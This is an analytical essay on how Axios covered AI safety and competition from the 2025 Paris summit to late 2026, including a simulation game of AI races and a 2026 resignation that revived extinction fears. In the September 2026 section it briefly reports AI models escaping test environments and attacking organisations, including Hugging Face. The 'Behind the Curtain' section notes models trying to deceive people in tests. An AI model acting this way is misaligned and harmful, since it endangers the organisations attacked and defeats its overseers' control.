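Most analysts agreed with Axios that the emphasis had shifted. Mark Scott of DFRLab, a research group that studies digital policy, wrote that attention had moved "almost exclusively" to competition. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the political theorist Rob Reich gave three causes: France's ambitions in AI, the movement for open-source models, and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had come close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. He thought DeepSeek also undermined the charge, which Vance repeated in Paris, that safety rules mainly protect big companies from competitors. Reich's example shows that newcomers can catch up, but not that they could still do so under costly rules.

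His Stanford colleague Riana Pfefferkorn found a "growing depth and diversity" of safety research at the side events, much of it on present-day harms. This supports Finlay's hopeful remark to Axios, although Finlay was talking about the whole summit.

Campos and Touzet called Paris a setback for managing AI risk. They proposed that future summits have two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for its public benefits, so that a large and varied meeting would not crowd out frontier AI.

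Others welcomed the change. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting a precautionary approach to regulation. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made a more careful case in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). He considers existential risk a distraction from dangers that governments can assess now, such as AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. He wanted public institutes to keep testing models for these dangers and for bias. He even regretted that the United States and Britain had not signed, because their signatures would have helped push "speculative" risks to the margins.

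His reading has two problems. The Paris declaration mentions neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks, so governments did not replace remote dangers with the urgent ones on his list. Attention to extinction also does not obviously detract from his priorities. The British and American institutes whose tests he praises grew out of the Bletchley summit, and a test for biological weapons knowledge is useful whether one fears a local attack or a global pandemic.

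MacCarthy is more convincing when he argues that less talk of extinction need not mean less regulation. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, also welcomed the move away from existential threats but still called the summit a missed opportunity for global governance.

### Fried's other reports from Paris

Fried's coverage that week was more cautious than the 12 February report alone suggests. On 10 February, Axios led the newsletter with the summit's "high stakes". Fried wrote that super-powerful AI might be a couple of years away and that society had "precious little time to prepare". She reported that critics found a leaked draft of the declaration vague and that the United States was unlikely to sign it. She also listed two practical results that the 12 February report leaves out: a $400 million partnership for public-interest AI called Current AI, and a $24 million project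 to provide free online safety tools.

She also discussed the summit outside Axios, in WBUR's radio segment *Artificial intelligence is helping Trump slash the government* (10 February 2025) and Washington AI Network's podcast episode *Paris AI Action Summit* (14 February 2025).

Her most substantial piece on safety from Paris was an interview with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which led the newsletter on 14 February. In that issue, Axios wrongly described the summit declaration as "a communique on AI safety", when its subject was inclusive and sustainable AI. Hassabis told Fried that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. He said rules would work only if most countries accepted them, because otherwise nations would compete with one another. He supported open science but worried that open-source models could help people with harmful aims.

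Hassabis works for Pichai, whose warning about "missing out" opened the earlier report. On 10 February, Fried had quoted Hassabis saying that the decline in international cooperation "doesn't bode well", so Axios already had the interview when it wrote about the mood at the Grand Palais. The 12 February report presented Google's view of the summit only through Pichai.

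## Competition, security and renewed extinction fears, March 2025 to December 2026

Three weeks after the Paris summit, the AI+ issue of 3 March 2025 led with two items on the summit's themes. The first described a role-playing game in which companies and governments race to build powerful AI, and the second covered governments that treat AI safety as a matter of security. Neither item has a byline.

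### A game about an AI race

Academics have been developing the game, Intelligence Rising, since 2019, Axios reported. Usually, four teams play the roles of governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full session takes four to five hours.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by the game's designers Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, explains the rules. Each turn, every team divides its research effort and chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything a government or company might do. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' moves, and they can keep their own secret. A facilitator then decides the outcome using each team's resources, a good deal of judgement and sometimes a die. Research leads towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much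 as farming or the steam engine did.

The paper covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies usually ended up in a race, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that were losing often used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take over its chip factories. In the games that ended well, rivals almost always coordinated.

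Axios included the first two findings but left out the most striking one. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew about the risks. Some teams paused earlier, before building human-level AI, and those games often went better.

According to Axios, the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. That is too strong, because the game starts from conditions that resemble a race and so can't show that a race is likely. It can only suggest what people might do once they are in one. Even there the evidence is limited:

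- The findings are the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper.
- The facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.
- One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.
- Most players knew more about AI than the general public, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

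Gruetzemacher and colleagues state all of these limits, but the newsletter didn't mention any of them or the number of games. Players also know that nobody dies if they lose, so they may take risks that a real executive would not.

Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States and that things were "really not looking good" for responsible development. In the games, a switch from a Democratic to a Republican president made other countries less able to rely on American agreements. But the designers found that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one, so the result reflects how the players imagined a Republican president as much as how one would behave.

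The longer web version, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), doesn't name its writer either. The item could be Fried's, but nothing on either page connects it to her.

### From safety to security

Gruetzemacher thought governments might still give priority to AI safety if they treated it as part of national security. Britain had just made such a change. On 13 February, Axios (2025) reported that the government would rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the government officially announced the change the next day at the Munich Security Conference. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that AI was something to "supercharge, not suppress" and that the institute would protect national security by focusing on the most serious risks.

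In his written statement of 24 February, published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle wrote that Britain could not get the economic benefits of AI "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents", and he mentioned crime as well as national security. Without this statement, it would be easy to read the change as Britain giving up on safety to please the Trump administration, and Axios did set it beside Vance's remark in Paris about "hand-wringing".

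Axios warned in the second item of its 3 March newsletter that such a change might leave out ethical concerns like bias. It also wrote that experts "universally agree" that AI security means protecting models from hacks, data breaches and poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the country from harm done with AI, rather than protecting AI models from attackers. A company could guard its model perfectly against theft and still sell it to a customer who uses it to plan a cyberattack. The newsletter item doesn't distinguish the two meanings, so a reader could think the British institute would now focus on protecting companies' software. The harms most likely to be neglected under Kyle's definition were the everyday ones Harris had described in London in 2023.

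Sam Sabin, who covers cybersecurity for Axios, probably wrote this item. It had appeared three days earlier as the lead story in the cybersecurity newsletter *Axios Codebook* (Sabin, 2025), and AI+ reprinted a shorter version. In the original, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, said that everything done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway", so the new names might make little difference. The shorter version changed the balance by omitting this doubt while keeping his worry that people would come to see AI safety as censorship.

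### New Delhi and Washington, early 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, delegates came from more than 100 countries, and the stated aim was to move the conversation towards "demonstrable impact".

Axios' main report on the summit, *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026), has no byline, so it is uncertain whether Fried wrote it. It described a forum that had begun with AI safety and become a place where governments made deals with mostly American companies. OpenAI announced a partnership with the Tata Group, Nvidia was working with local providers on AI infrastructure, and Google DeepMind had an agreement with Indian government agencies on science and education. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi prompted a line of executives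 on stage to raise their joined hands, only Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands, and each raised a fist instead.

Axios saw all this as continuing the shift "toward business" that began in Paris. The deals support that reading, though the report doesn't cover what governments agreed on safety. The most useful criticism came from Alexandra Reeves Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had also attended the Bletchley and Paris summits. She credited the Indian organisers with including more voices, but complained that hosts took no care to build on the previous summit's results. Her complaint fits what happened to the Seoul pledges in Paris.

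Public fear of AI took up more of the AI+ newsletter a month later, on 26 March 2026. That issue led with Axios's own AI+DC Summit, under the headline "AI optimism collides with public fear". Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, called AI an "equalizer" and urged rival companies to cooperate on shared values around safety. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, cited data showing AI was less popular with Americans than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. He warned that AI companies would face "pitchforks" from left and right if they ignored people's fears, but he also called a proposed moratorium on new data centres "idiocy".

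The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisted that the administration could promote AI and still respond to public concern. Axios reported that he kept returning to President Trump's pledge on energy bills when pressed about jobs, children's safety and rising costs. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, talked about harm to children and to communities near data centres. Nobody quoted in the item mentioned extinction, and the main objections to the industry's optimism were still about present harms.

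This item is unsigned too. Fried hosts the summit series, and the issue ends with a first-person note about seeing the cherry blossoms between the rehearsal and the event, so she probably presented the issue, but that doesn't establish that she wrote its lead. The most recent stories on her Axios staff page, all from that month, are about business and competition. They include "Welcome to the AI agent arms race" and reports on OpenAI closing its video app and Nvidia selling chips to China.

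### The resignation of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the post received 159 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

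Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years, and the same basic point had appeared in the 2023 extinction statement, which had far more famous signatories. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought the public was readier to listen because the risks had become more concrete. Anthropic's models had escaped from closed test environments and compromised at least three organisations, and an OpenAI system had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Public opinion had also turned against AI more generally.

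Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development. Hawley, who had focused on children and data centres in March, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Amodei and Altman then called for slower development, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

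Axios covered the subject heavily, but the articles discussed here are either by reporters other than Fried or have no byline. Madison Mills interviewed Coxon, who had given up his equity to leave. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. The designers of Intelligence Rising had seen their players do something similar. Coxon's account is better evidence because he had worked inside two of the companies, though he is only one former employee.

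Two unsigned articles explained "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gave estimates of up to 99.99%. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate was 10% to 20%, and who said that giving such numbers was "just making a wild guess". The article warned that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

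Axios didn't always keep those meanings apart. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put Amodei's 25% beside Hinton's estimate for human extinction, but Amodei was talking about things going "really, really badly", which is a wider category. The same article compared a 10% risk of doom to boarding a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The comparison explains why people outside the laboratories were shocked, but p(doom) is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, whereas the risk of flying is calculated from past flights and crashes. Even if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, there would still be about a 1% chance of everyone dying within a decade, so the figure doesn't need to be exact to matter.

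### Reporting and advocacy at Axios

"Behind the Curtain", the column by Axios founders Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, contrasts most sharply with Fried's work. An instalment from February 2024 mostly collected warnings and promises from people who build AI. It also included Scott Rosenberg's remark that both sides had a self-serving reason to call the technology enormously powerful.

By June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column had become more of an argument. It took up a question from Amodei about whether the people predicting disaster might be right, and argued that companies do not understand how their models work, yet need them to act with little supervision to justify the money spent on them. Models had already tried to deceive people in tests, and competition discouraged everyone from slowing down. The column comes much closer to a complete case for existential risk than any of the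 short news items, and it supplies some of the steps that the June 2024 newsletter left out when it called the early scenarios far-fetched.

The column is weaker as a test of that case. It quotes nobody who thinks the danger is negligible, and it treats the resignations of at least ten employees as a reason to take the danger seriously. Resignations are good evidence that people are sincere, but not that they are right. The column also quotes Sundar Pichai, who had said in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out, as saying that the underlying risk of doom was "actually pretty high", although he expected humanity to rally against it.

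On 12 September 2026, VandeHei (2026) went further in *Behind the Curtain* and called for action. He accused the White House, Congress and the leading companies of making "no serious effort" to control AI. Fried's Paris reporting relied instead on what other people told her, with objections under their usual labels. That made it easier to check, but she made much of her argument through her choice of speakers, while VandeHei made his openly. Fried was also concerned, and had warned during the Paris summit that time to prepare was short.

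### The Paris report in hindsight

Shortly after the Paris summit, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that sweeping changes in the consensus on AI rarely last. He expected the consensus of 2026 to be "quite different". He also thought India would probably repeat what he saw as France's mistakes.

Both forecasts were fairly accurate, at different times of the year. The New Delhi summit in February went much as the Paris summit had, and in September senators and millions of ordinary people began discussing extinction. However, "quite different" is a vague prediction, and Wildeford didn't say what would prove it wrong. He also expected opinion to settle somewhere between the extremes, and a few months of alarm are not enough to confirm that.

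The events of September 2026 therefore qualify the Paris story but do not overturn it, since Fried and her colleagues had reported what people at one summit emphasised. They are evidence against reading the story as a sign that the fear of extinction was over. The AI+ headline of May 2024, "Doomers have lost the AI fight", now looks much less accurate than the Paris story.

The incentives seen in Paris also persisted after the mood changed. President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown and attacked Anthropic, Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts*. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between companies and countries might be incompatible with safety. Governments did start to discuss the dangers again, but outside the summit series that began at Bletchley Park. After a US-China summit in September, the United States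 announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. In November, Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.
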